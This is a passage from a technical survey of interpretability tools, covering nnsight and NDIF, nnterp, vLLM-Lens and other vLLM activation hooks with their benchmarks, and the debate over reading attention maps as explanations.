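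NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* marks the 8B and 70B Llama models as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 as "warm", presumably because the two larger models don't fit in memory together. The page lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four smaller A40s each. The eight H200s have about 1,130 GB of memory in total. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB at 16 bits per weight, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, needs 671 GB even at 8 bits.

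Use is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the publicly funded hardware to teaching and research by users with a US affiliation or collaborator. Anyone can install nnsight and run it on their own machines. People who don't program can try Workbench, a browser interface to NDIF that entered public beta in October 2025. None of these tools gives access to the internals of proprietary models such as Claude or GPT, whose owners would have to offer a similar service themselves.

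### The timings of 2024

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared nnsight with three other libraries on one machine with four H100 GPUs. They measured the time to load a model and the time to run activation patching on 32 prompts from the Mary and John task. The fourth library, baukit, is an earlier tool by David Bau, who leads the Northeastern group. Times are in seconds:

| Library | Load Llama 3.1 8B | Patch GPT-2 XL | Patch Gemma 7B | Patch Llama 3.1 8B |
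|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnsight | 5.99 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| TransformerLens | 20.63 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| pyvene | 5.74 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| baukit | 4.53 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |

They concluded that speed is no reason to prefer one library over another on one's own hardware. The only exception they named was TransformerLens's loading time, which they attributed to converting the weights. The table shows a second exception, since TransformerLens took 2.8 times as long as nnsight to patch GPT-2 XL, though it was slightly faster on Gemma. Dumas cites the same analysis as evidence that nnsight matches or beats TransformerLens on speed and uses less memory. The Gemma result contradicts the speed claim, and the main comparison doesn't measure memory.

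"NNsight and NDIF" compares running OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters locally and through NDIF. Local loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF already had the models in memory and added a roughly constant communication delay, so remote execution was faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. On a busy public service, users also have to wait in a queue.

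The last comparison was with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run some of a model's layers. The team set up private copies of Petals and NDIF on a single GPU, with a network speed of about 60 MB per second. The two performed about equally when only running the model. NDIF was much faster at activation patching, because Petals had to send the hidden states to the user's computer for editing and receive them back.

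All of these figures are out of date, because nnsight has since dropped the graph and TransformerLens has stopped rewriting models. According to the guide, a trace now adds about 0.3 milliseconds of setup, plus at most 0.2 milliseconds for each value the code reads. Saving all 12 layers of GPT-2 adds about 0.7 milliseconds in one trace and about 6 milliseconds in twelve separate traces.

### Errors in deferred code

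Debugging has become easier since version 0.5. `print` and Python's `breakpoint()` work inside a block, and on NDIF the printed text comes back as log messages. nnsight rewrites error reports so they point to the line the user wrote instead of the line in the compiled copy. `model.scan()` runs the block on fake tensors, which catches shape errors before the real run.

Most of the remaining mistakes raise no error. Suppose a user saves a layer's output, sets it to zero in place and saves it again to compare the two. Both names refer to the same tensor, so the "before" value is also zero and the edit appears to have done nothing. To keep the original values, the user has to save a copy with `.clone()` before the edit.

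During text generation, a loop over `tracer.iter[:]` repeats an intervention for every new token, but nnsight skips all the code after the loop with only a warning. The loop has no fixed end, so it is still waiting for another token when generation stops. A loop with a fixed end, such as `tracer.iter[:5]`, avoids this.

### Different names, and a tuple that became a tensor

nnsight uses Hugging Face's code as it is, so it also inherits the names that each model's programmers chose:

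| Part | GPT-2 | Llama | nnterp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | `transformer.wte` | `model.embed_tokens` | `embed_tokens` |
| List of layers | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` | `layers` |
| Attention in a layer | `attn` | `self_attn` | `self_attn` |
| Final normalisation | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` | `ln_final` |

The last column lists the module names used in nnterp, Clément Dumas's library, which are the same for all models. A wrong name is only a nuisance because it stops the program immediately. Changes in what a module returns are more dangerous because they may not cause an error.

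Up to version 4.53 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, a Llama or Qwen layer returned a tuple, a fixed list whose first item was the tensor of hidden states. Researchers therefore wrote `output[0]` to get that tensor. From version 4.54, the same layers returned the tensor directly. `output[0]` remained valid code, but it now selected the first prompt in the batch. For a batch of 32 prompts, three common ways of zeroing activations changed as follows:

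| Code | Before 4.54 | From 4.54 |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0][:] = 0` | Zeroes every token in all 32 prompts | Zeroes every token in the first prompt only |
| `output[0][:, -1] = 0` | Zeroes the last token of each prompt | Zeroes the last coordinate of each token in the first prompt |
| `output[0][:, -1, :] = 0` | Zeroes the last token of each prompt | Stops with an error |

Only the third version alerts the user. With the first, an ablation that changes the model's answer on all 32 prompts would appear to change it on only one, and the researcher could reasonably conclude that the layer hardly matters. The same line still works with a batch of one prompt, so a quick test wouldn't reveal the problem. Dumas says the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, but doesn't say which ones.

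The output of a GPT-2 layer has since changed in the same way. nnsight's guide for AI agents still treats it as a tuple and writes `output[0][:] = 0`, while the README for version 0.8.4 states that it is a plain tensor. Someone who copies the older line into a current installation and runs several prompts in a batch will zero the output for only the first. Printing the shape of the value before changing it would expose all of these cases. Recording the version of Transformers with the results also helps, since the same script can run a different experiment after an update.

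### nnterp

nnterp is a thin layer on top of nnsight that addresses both problems. It loads the original Hugging Face model and adds its standard names as aliases, so the old names keep working. It also provides accessors such as `model.layers_output[5]`, which read or set the hidden states whether the layer returns a tuple or a tensor. The same line then works for GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. For a model with unfamiliar names, the user can supply the translation in a short configuration.

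Each time nnterp loads a model, it checks that the outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights add up to 1 if the user has enabled access to them, that an intervention changes the output, and that skipping a layer doesn't break the order of computation. Dumas reports that these checks caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the day that version was released.

He calls them sanity checks and doesn't claim that they prove a model correct. An intervention can change the output and still be the wrong one. Access to attention weights is the most fragile part, because it depends on variable names in Hugging Face's code, which a new release can change. It also requires a slower implementation of attention.

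nnterp's standard names cover fewer activations than TransformerLens's hook points. When Dumas described the library in November 2025, the names covered the inputs and outputs of layers, attention blocks and MLP blocks. He listed queries, keys, values, MLP neurons and the router scores of mixture-of-experts models as future work. To repeat the "truth" experiment on GPT-2, a user would still have to know that the matrix called `down_proj` in Llama's code is called `c_proj` in GPT-2's. Dumas was also exploring how to run nnterp on NDIF, so an experiment on a 405-billion-parameter model had to use nnsight directly, with Hugging Face's names for that model.

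## vLLM-Lens and access inside fast inference engines

nnsight and TransformerLens usually run a model on Hugging Face's code. An inference engine such as vLLM generates text about ten times as fast, but the techniques behind that speed put the activations out of reach of an ordinary hook. vLLM-Lens, a plug-in for vLLM that came out in 2026, restores part of the access.

### How an engine runs a model

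Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the prompt. In decoding, it produces one token per forward pass and reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from memory (the KV cache) instead of recomputing them.

Requests finish at different times, so with a fixed batch, a growing share of the GPU would sit idle until the longest answer was complete. vLLM therefore assembles a new batch for every forward pass. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) explain in *OrigaMI* that the engine puts all the tokens of a pass into one array with a row for each token, whichever request they belong to. A new 14-token prompt, a request decoding its next token and a new 6-token prompt make 21 rows. A hook written for Hugging Face's layout goes wrong here, much as old code did after the change in Transformers 4.54. For example, `output[:, -1] = 0` would zero the last coordinate of every token instead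 of the last token of each prompt.

Large models also need several GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices inside each layer, so every GPU computes part of every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a block of consecutive layers and passes the hidden states from one to the next. Either way, a hook on one GPU may have access to only some of the neurons or layers.

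Compiled execution also prevents hooks from running. A GPU runs small programs called kernels, which the CPU normally launches one by one. At start-up, vLLM records the launches of a whole forward pass as a CUDA graph, which it then replays with almost no work for the CPU. The recording has fixed array sizes and memory addresses and contains only GPU operations. A hook's Python code doesn't run during the replay, so the engine has to go back to launching kernels individually, which is called eager mode. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that CUDA graphs made Qwen-2.5-7B decode 1.26 times as fast on an H100, with one request at a time. On the slower L4, the gain was only 3%, because the bottleneck was the GPU rather than the launches.

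Hooks cannot read attention patterns in these engines. FlashAttention, the standard method they use to compute attention, works through the pattern in small blocks and never writes it to the GPU's main memory.

### One request through vLLM-Lens

Alan Cooney developed vLLM-Lens, and the code is in one of the UK government's GitHub repositories. According to PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, version 1.0.0 came out on March 13 and 1.1.0 on April 14. The user adds instructions to an ordinary vLLM request:

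```python
SamplingParams(max_tokens=1, extra_args={"output_residual_stream": [15]})
```

This returns the residual stream at layer 15 along with the generated text. A request can also steer the model, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to change its behaviour. For that, the user supplies the vector, the layers, a scale and the token positions. *vLLM Lens* describes what happens next:

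1. The plug-in takes the instructions out of the request, attaches PyTorch hooks if they aren't there yet, and sends any steering vectors to vLLM's worker processes, usually one per GPU.
2. During the forward pass, a hook looks up two lists that vLLM keeps for its own use: the row at which each request starts, and the identity of each request.
3. The hook copies or edits only the rows of the requests that need it.
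4. The plug-in moves the copies to CPU memory and compresses them without loss. When a request finishes, it collects them and attaches them to the response.

For the batch of 21 rows, step 3 amounts to this:

```python
# hidden has 21 rows; the requests start at rows 0, 14 and 15
saved = hidden[0:14].cpu()            # the first request reads this layer
hidden[14:15] += scale * vector       # the second request steers it
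                                      # rows 15 to 20 stay as they are
```

vLLM's scheduler often runs a little past the point where an answer ends, so the plug-in also trims activations that belong to surplus tokens.

Under tensor parallelism, the GPUs add up their partial results, so each one has a full copy of the residual stream. vLLM-Lens reads the copy on one GPU but has to edit every copy. If it changed only one, the GPUs would compute their shares of the next layer from different inputs.

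### The single-GPU benchmark

In a test by vLLM-Lens's developers, each tool generated 1,000 completions with OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on prompts from the Alpaca dataset. The tools saved the residual stream at one layer for every token.

| Compared with | Result for vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| Plain Hugging Face Transformers | 8.1 times faster |
| nnsight 0.6.3 on vLLM | 10.6 times faster |
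| TransformerLens | 44.8 times faster |
| vLLM alone, saving nothing | About 20% slower |

The first and last rows together show that vLLM alone is roughly ten times as fast as Hugging Face. The engine therefore accounts for the whole speed gain, and the plug-in reduces that gain somewhat. This also explains why the 2024 timings of nnsight, TransformerLens and pyvene were so close. None of those libraries ran on a fast engine, and the test measured patching rather than text generation for many requests.

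Surprisingly, nnsight was slower than plain Hugging Face even though it used the same engine as vLLM-Lens. The developers attributed most of the slowdown to problems that nnsight's team was already fixing. In a provisional test, a development version of nnsight with the fix matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. The figure of 10.6 therefore applies to one release of nnsight and is weak evidence about its design.

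Two features of the test favoured vLLM-Lens. Its developers ran the test on Isambard, the cluster on which they had tuned vLLM-Lens. They also set the batch size for the tools that don't run on vLLM by starting at 512 prompts and halving until the run fitted in memory, so a tool with room for 250 prompts would have run with 128. vLLM adjusts its batches automatically. However, the developers expect vLLM-Lens to have a larger advantage when requests in the same batch need different operations, which the test didn't include.

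nnsight and TransformerLens have both changed since the benchmark, and vLLM was at 0.29.0 by September 2026, according to PyPI. Someone choosing a tool for speed should time the current releases on their own task.

### Up to a trillion parameters

A second test ran three probes on 371 texts, on a cluster whose machines had four H100 GPUs each. The last column multiplies the running time by the number of GPUs:

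| Model | Parameters (billions) | Machines | Pipeline × tensor split | Time (min:s) | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 1 | 1 × 2 | 1:58 | 4 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 | 1 | 1 × 4 | 1:56 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 4 | 4 × 4 | 3:22 | 54 |
| GLM 5 (8-bit) | 745 | 5 | 5 × 4 | 5:43 | 114 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 4 | 4 × 4 | 4:26 | 71 |

Kimi K2.5 took 0.7 seconds per text on sixteen H100s. Its trillion parameters would need 2,000 GB at 16 bits each, but the GPUs have 1,280 GB in total (80 GB each), so the weights must have been stored in a more compact format.

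The table doesn't compare vLLM-Lens with any other tool. The developers tried nnsight on vLLM across several machines, but it ran out of memory with more than about 100 texts, even on small models. The test shows that vLLM-Lens works at this scale, but the developers give no times for vLLM without the plug-in, so it is unclear how much of each running time the plug-in adds.

### Residual stream only

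vLLM-Lens gives access to the residual stream and nothing else. Silencing head 8 in layer 0, a few lines in TransformerLens, would require a change to the plug-in's source code. The developers consider this easy for coding agents, and they recommend nnsight or TransformerLens to users who want more flexibility from the start.

Some patching experiments remain possible with addition alone. If a user has saved the same position from a clean and a corrupted run, adding the difference to the corrupted run replaces one vector with the other:

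```
corrupted + (clean − corrupted) = clean
```

This takes two runs to collect the vectors and a third to apply the difference. The plug-in's `norm_match` option is switched off in the third run so that the difference keeps its size. At 16-bit precision, the result also has rounding error. The method can't isolate what a single head or MLP neuron contributes, because the residual stream contains only the sum of all contributions.

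### Three other routes into vLLM

vLLM's own developers, IBM and a group at the University of Maryland have each built another way to get at activations:

| Tool | Reads | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Residual stream, by steering |
| vLLM's hidden-state extraction | Hidden states of the prompt | Nothing |
| vLLM Hook, version 1 (IBM) | Hidden states, queries, keys | Hidden states, by steering |
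| DMI (Maryland) | Residual stream, queries, keys, values, MLP activations, logits | Nothing yet |

vLLM has included a feature for extracting hidden states since version 0.18.0. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that it began as a tool for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large model checks several at once. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had code to pass them on. The feature adds a dummy draft model that does no computation and stores the hidden states in its own KV cache. A second component then writes them to disk. For 8,000 tokens, four layers and a width of 4,096, the file is 268 MB.

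vLLM's hidden state extraction feature saves states only for prompt tokens, so studying a model while it generates its answer requires another tool. Users also have to turn off chunked prefill, which processes long prompts in pieces. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* warns that the last layer's states come without the final normalisation. Multiplying them directly by the unembedding matrix would give the wrong logits.

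The team behind DMI, a competitor, has measured what the feature costs. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* reports the loss in prefill speed for Qwen3-4B on one A100 GPU, leaving out the time for permanent storage:

| Prompts per batch | vLLM's extraction | DMI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | 14.0% |
| 8 | 40.1% | 6.9% |
| 32 | 41.7% | 2.7% |

The page's headline, 15 to 17 times lower overhead, applies to batches of 16 and 32. For a single prompt the difference is small.

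DMI uses a different kind of hook. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a GPU operation that copies an activation into a reserved buffer and returns at once. A CUDA graph can include this copy because it doesn't involve the CPU. A separate thread then moves the data to main memory while the model keeps running. On Hugging Face's code, with seven hooks per layer, DMI slowed generation by 0.4% to 6.8%, compared with 34% to 60% for PyTorch hooks and 54% to 71% for nnsight. On vLLM, the average slowdown was about 6% under moderate load. When the team replaced the GPU buffer with Python callbacks in a smaller test, the overhead per decoding step rose from 5% to 64%, nearly all of it from slower computation rather than data transfer.

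These figures hold only while the link between GPU and CPU can carry the data fast enough. In a prefill test with 325 hooks, including attention patterns from a slower attention method, the overhead was between 575% and 726%. DMI can drop the data for some requests in such cases, which reduced the overhead from 692% to 56% in one test. The link's limited speed also casts doubt on the 2.7% in the table. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* reports that DMI output about 13 times as much data in this comparison as vLLM's feature, which saves 37 hidden states per token. At 16 bits per value and 24,000 tokens per second, that comes to nearly 60 GB per second, about twice what an A100's link to the CPU can carry. Either the run was short enough for buffers to hold the excess or some of the data never left the GPU, so a long recording would be slower.

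A DMI hook can also slightly change the model's output, because it forces the GPU to write out a value that would otherwise stay inside a combined operation, which changes the rounding. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B at 16-bit precision, hooks on queries and keys changed the output, while most others left it bit-for-bit identical. DMI runs on Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 models, and steering is planned but not yet supported, according to ProjectDMX's *DMI*.

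Published measurements of how much vLLM Hook's first version slows inference differ widely. Yu and colleagues called it unusable. At one request per second, they measured a median wait for the first token of 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 without it. Ko and Chen, who created the tool at IBM, reported in *vLLM.hook* (2026) that monitoring selected attention heads lengthened a run from 1.060 to 1.072 seconds, about 1%. Steering took 2.712 seconds, compared with 2.672 for vLLM without steering and 25.122 for steering on Hugging Face. The two teams tested different workloads. Yu and colleagues copied every layer's hidden states to the CPU, pausing the model during each copy, while Ko and Chen used a few hooks.

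IBM's *vLLM.hook* also compares the plug-in with vLLM's extraction feature. It reports that saving only the last token's state is much faster, and that the plug-in avoids losing KV cache memory on the GPU to the draft model. The draft model is a dummy, so that memory presumably holds the stored hidden states.

Neither set of timings applies to version 1, which IBM described in November 2026. This version writes activations to fixed buffers from within the CUDA graph, and PyTorch hooks are now an option for eager mode. *vLLM Hook v1* claims a "small decoding overhead" but gives no number. The plug-in saves queries and keys and can recompute attention patterns from them for chosen heads, but it doesn't read the patterns directly.

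### Interventions inside the CUDA graph

Steering is the easiest intervention to build into a recorded graph, because adding a vector is always the same GPU operation. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) found that EasySteer, a steering tool on vLLM, was 10.8 to 22.3 times faster than earlier steering software. Its current fast mode handles only simple cases. Blum and colleagues found that more complex interventions fall back to a mode that runs partly in Python and can reduce throughput by up to 39%.

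OrigaMI extends the fast path to more kinds of experiment. The user specifies what to read or write, at which layers and under what condition, and a compiler inserts the matching GPU operations before vLLM records its graphs. One example compares the hidden state at layer 12 with a reference vector and adds a steering vector at layers 15 to 23 only if the two are similar enough. The result stays on the GPU, so the graph does not wait for Python. To apply an intervention to some requests and not others, OrigaMI keeps a table of ones and zeros at a fixed address and updates it before each pass, and the recorded operations look up the relevant rows.

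Steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B this way raised the time between tokens by 1.2% over plain vLLM. With nnsight the increase was 154%, and with TransformerLens 443%.

OrigaMI can also return attention weights, using a modified FlashAttention that keeps only those above a threshold. The weights in each row add up to 1, so at most 20 per row can reach 0.05, however long the text is. On prompts of about 16,000 tokens, this method added 4.9% to the time between tokens, compared with 22.7% for recomputing the weights.

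Running experiments at high speed still limits researchers, now mainly because they have to fix the experiment in advance. OrigaMI comes with 15 ready-made GPU operations, and anything else requires a custom operation that never waits for the CPU. nnsight is much better suited to code that reads a value, prints it and decides in Python what to change next. An engine's shortcuts can also interfere with the experiment. vLLM reuses the KV cache when two requests begin with the same text, and OrigaMI doesn't support different interventions on requests that share such a cache. This would affect a patching study, which runs the same prompt repeatedly with one change each time.

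## BertViz, the Learning Interpretability Tool and the reading of attention

Researchers were visualising attention patterns by 2017, years before TransformerLens. Many treated these visualisations as explanations, assuming that the words with the most attention had determined the model's answer. Experiments published from 2019 onwards cast doubt on that interpretation, though attention maps still have narrower uses.

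### One cell of an attention map

The weight that a head gives to token j when it processes token i is

```
α_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d)
```

where q_i is the query at position i, k_j is the key at position j, and d is the length of both vectors. In GPT-2 the sum runs from the first token to token i. In BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, it runs over the whole input.

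Take the text "The cat sat" and a tiny head with d = 4. If the query for "sat" is (1, 1, 0, 2), the calculation goes as follows:

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | exp | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| cat | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| sat | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

The last column is the bottom row of this head's attention map. The value vector of "The" has a weight of 0.67 in the weighted average the head computes at "sat". The weight doesn't depend on what that value vector contains, or on what the rest of the model does with the average.

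### BertViz and CircuitsVis

BertViz, which Jesse Vig started in 2018, made these attention maps easy to browse. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes its three views. The head view shows the text in two columns and connects the tokens with lines, using thickness for the attention weight and colour for the head. The model view shows a thumbnail of every head, with one row per layer. The neuron view shows the calculation in the table above, using colours instead of numbers.

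Vig used the neuron view on a GPT-2 head whose attention weights fall steadily with distance. The queries were almost the same for every token except the first, so the pattern hardly depended on the text, and a few of the 64 coordinates accounted for most of the decline. Vig also used the head view to examine the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by "She" or "He". In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". Vig presented this as a possible source of gender bias, but without an intervention on the head it is only a correlation in two sentences.

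BertViz still works but is rarely updated. Ecosyste.ms' *BertViz* record, checked in April 2025, dates the last update to August 2023, while RepoPi's *jessevig bertviz* lists a newer commit from January 8, 2026. The latest release is 1.4.1, according to Gitpedia's *Bertviz*. The neuron view supports only the versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa that come with the tool, according to SourcePulse's *bertviz by jessevig*. The other two views accept attention weights from any model that returns them.

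People who use TransformerLens usually draw attention with CircuitsVis, a set of web components that Python code can call from a notebook. Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *CircuitsVis*, give the library's standard citation, and its design follows PySvelte, an earlier library from Anthropic. It takes the cached pattern directly:

```python
import circuitsvis as cv

logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt, remove_batch_dim=True)
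cv.attention.attention_patterns(
    tokens=model.to_str_tokens(prompt),
    attention=cache["blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern"],    # 12 × 15 × 15 for the Mary and John prompt
)
```

By default, the notebook loads the drawing code from the internet, so the picture may stay blank offline. CircuitsVis belongs to the same GitHub organisation as TransformerLens, but its 2023 citation is not evidence that it is still maintained.

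### The dispute over explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) is the best-known criticism of using attention as explanation. Jain and Wallace studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, rather than transformers. In each model, a single attention layer averaged the BiLSTM's hidden states before the final prediction. They reasoned that if the attention weights explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

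The first test in "Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words of each text by attention and by two other measures, the gradient (how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the word's input) and the change in the output after deleting the word. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings, is 1 if they put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. Between attention and gradients, the average τ was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews, about 0.1 on a task that separates baseball posts from hockey posts, and 0.20 on questions about CNN articles. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM encoder with a simpler one that processes each word separately, the IMDb figure rose to about 0.65. They attributed the difference to the BiLSTM's hidden state at each word, which also contains information from the words around it, so a weight on that state applies to more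 than the one word.

For its second test, "Attention is not Explanation" kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. Shuffling the weights 100 times often barely altered the prediction. On one negative film review, the median change was 0.006. The paper then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. It measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. Many examples came close to 0.69. In the same film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. Positive cases of diabetes in hospital records were an exception, probably because a few words there settle the diagnosis.

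Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's first test but not their second, in which they chose new weights separately for each text. In a real model, one trained component computes the weights for all texts. The model also reduces an average IMDb review of 179 tokens to one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

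"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested models with uniform attention. This made almost no difference to performance on two news datasets, so the paper dropped both because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". It then trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points to measure how much the attention weights vary between ordinary training runs. The weights were stable on short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) but varied a great deal on negative diabetes cases, so the alternative weights found for those cases are less remarkable.

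Next, they gave the BiLSTM's weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they would not help it. They also trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible, and tested its weights in the same way. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1:

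| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, own attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word model, uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word model, BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

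The BiLSTM's weights helped the simpler model on every dataset, so they contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets. The diabetes result is weaker evidence, because the adversary in that comparison had an F1 of only 0.690 on its own task and so was already a poor imitation.

Even so, other versions of the adversary matched the original model's F1 on all four datasets with an average divergence above 0.4. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation, but that anyone seeking the one faithful explanation of a prediction should be cautious. People who inspect a model's internals usually want the faithful explanation, so for them the reply confirms a milder version of the original warning. Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Is Attention Interpretable?* after altering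 the attention weights in trained text classifiers. Larger weights tended to matter more, but rankings that used gradients often predicted the effect of a change better.

### Value vectors and attention sinks

A further problem with transformers is that a head adds up value vectors multiplied by their weights, so a large weight on a short vector contributes little. Suppose the value vectors in the example have lengths 0.2 for "The", 3 for "cat" and 1 for "sat". Their contributions then have lengths 0.13, 0.27 and 0.24, so "The" contributes the least despite having the largest weight.

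In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues found that BERT's larger attention weights tended to go with shorter vectors for the separator token, which BERT puts at the end of each text segment. They ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia and compared each weight with the length of the vector it multiplies, measured after applying the head's output matrix. The rank correlation was −0.69 for the separator token, but only −0.06 for ordinary words.

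They also tested the corrected measure against human judgement. In a German-to-English translation model, they matched each English word with the German word that had the highest attention weight, then compared these pairs with pairs that people had marked. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights alone and 25.0% with weight times length. A dedicated word-alignment program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4%. The corrected measure can still mislead, because two long contributions can cancel out if they point in opposite directions, and later layers may ignore a direction altogether.

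In GPT-style models, the token with the large weight and the short vector is usually the first one, which researchers call an attention sink. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) counts a head as having a sink if at least 30% of its attention goes to the first token. Across five open models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the first token's value vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as the median value vector in the same head. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) gives the reason why such a head does almost nothing:

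```
‖output‖ ≤ Σ_j α_ij · ‖v_j‖
```

If a head puts nearly all its attention weight on a short vector, it adds little to the residual stream. A dark first column in an attention map therefore often means that the head is idle at those positions.

The first token can still affect the output. Removing the beginning-of-sequence token cut the logit difference in the TransformerLens notebook by more than half, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that sinks carry global information that affects the output. Researchers are still studying how sinks arise. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace them to the way attention averages value vectors, an effect that a few MLP neurons then amplify. They produced sinks at chosen positions by changing which tokens a position could attend to, or by increasing the variance of a token's vector.

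### What a map can still tell a user

An attention weight of zero is the easiest to interpret because it means the head moved nothing from that token to that position, whatever the value vector was, although another head may have done so. A large weight suggests where information moves, which the user can test by ablating the head or patching its output.

Similar attention maps don't imply similar behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, its mention in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model used it anyway and 1.2% when the model avoided it. "Do not" received 0.6% in both. These figures are averages over all heads, so they would not show a difference confined to one or two heads.

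More recent viewers compare many texts at once, because a head can behave differently on text outside the prompts in a study. *AttentionViz* (2023) plots queries and keys from many inputs in a shared space. In *HeadVis* (2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues describe a tool that Anthropic uses on Claude Haiku 3.5. It colours each token by the largest weight in its row of the attention map, and hovering over a token shows where that weight goes. They found that one head, which they knew from earlier work on line breaks, linked newlines to earlier newlines, the parts of a split word to each other, and the "776" in 1776 to the "1". When they varied the year in a fixed sentence, the link between the parts of the year was strong only from 1000 to 1986, a cut-off they had not noticed in the maps.

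Another of their cases shows how misleading token labels can be. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of that "a". Luger and colleagues suspected from the attention maps that the later head detects places that don't belong together. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. They also wrote 185 sentences that each name a country and list five cities, one of them foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head gave more weight from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others.

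Anthropic has published HeadVis's interface, but users must supply the software that computes the data for their own model. The public version doesn't accept new sentences, so testing them requires additional code.

### Large maps and fast kernels

A model produces one attention map for each head in each layer, which makes 144 maps for GPT-2 small, 384 for BERT-Large and 1,024 for Llama 3.1 8B. A map's size is the square of the prompt's length, so at 8,000 tokens one map has 64 million cells, far more than a screen has pixels. At 16 bits per number, Llama's 1,024 maps would take up 131 GB, about eight times as much as the model's weights.

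Fast attention kernels avoid this by never storing the grid. For the row in the example, a kernel that handles two tokens at a time would start with "The" and "cat". It keeps the sum of their exponentials, 8.39, and the running total 7.39·v(The) + 1.00·v(cat). The next block adds 2.72 to the sum and 2.72·v(sat) to the total. Dividing the total by 11.11 gives the head's output, and the weight 0.67 never exists as a separate number. (Real kernels also subtract the largest score so far, to keep the exponentials from overflowing.)

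Fast attention kernels don't build the whole grid of attention weights, so tools that display the weights have to switch to a slower implementation that does. Hugging Face calls it "eager", which is unrelated to vLLM's eager mode. To use BertViz with most current models, users have to load them with `attn_implementation="eager"`. Dumas listed four model families, including gpt-oss, for which nnterp could not yet return attention weights even with the slower implementation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the grids for a single layer take up about 4 GB at 8,000 tokens, so a prompt that fits in memory with a fast kernel may not fit without one.

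A user who needs only a few rows of the attention matrix can recompute them from saved queries and keys, as vLLM Hook does. For an 8,000-token prompt, one row of one head, such as the last token's, has 8,000 numbers, while the head's full matrix has 64 million. In Llama and similar models, the user must save the queries and keys after position encoding, or the recomputed weights will be wrong.

### Changing the input instead

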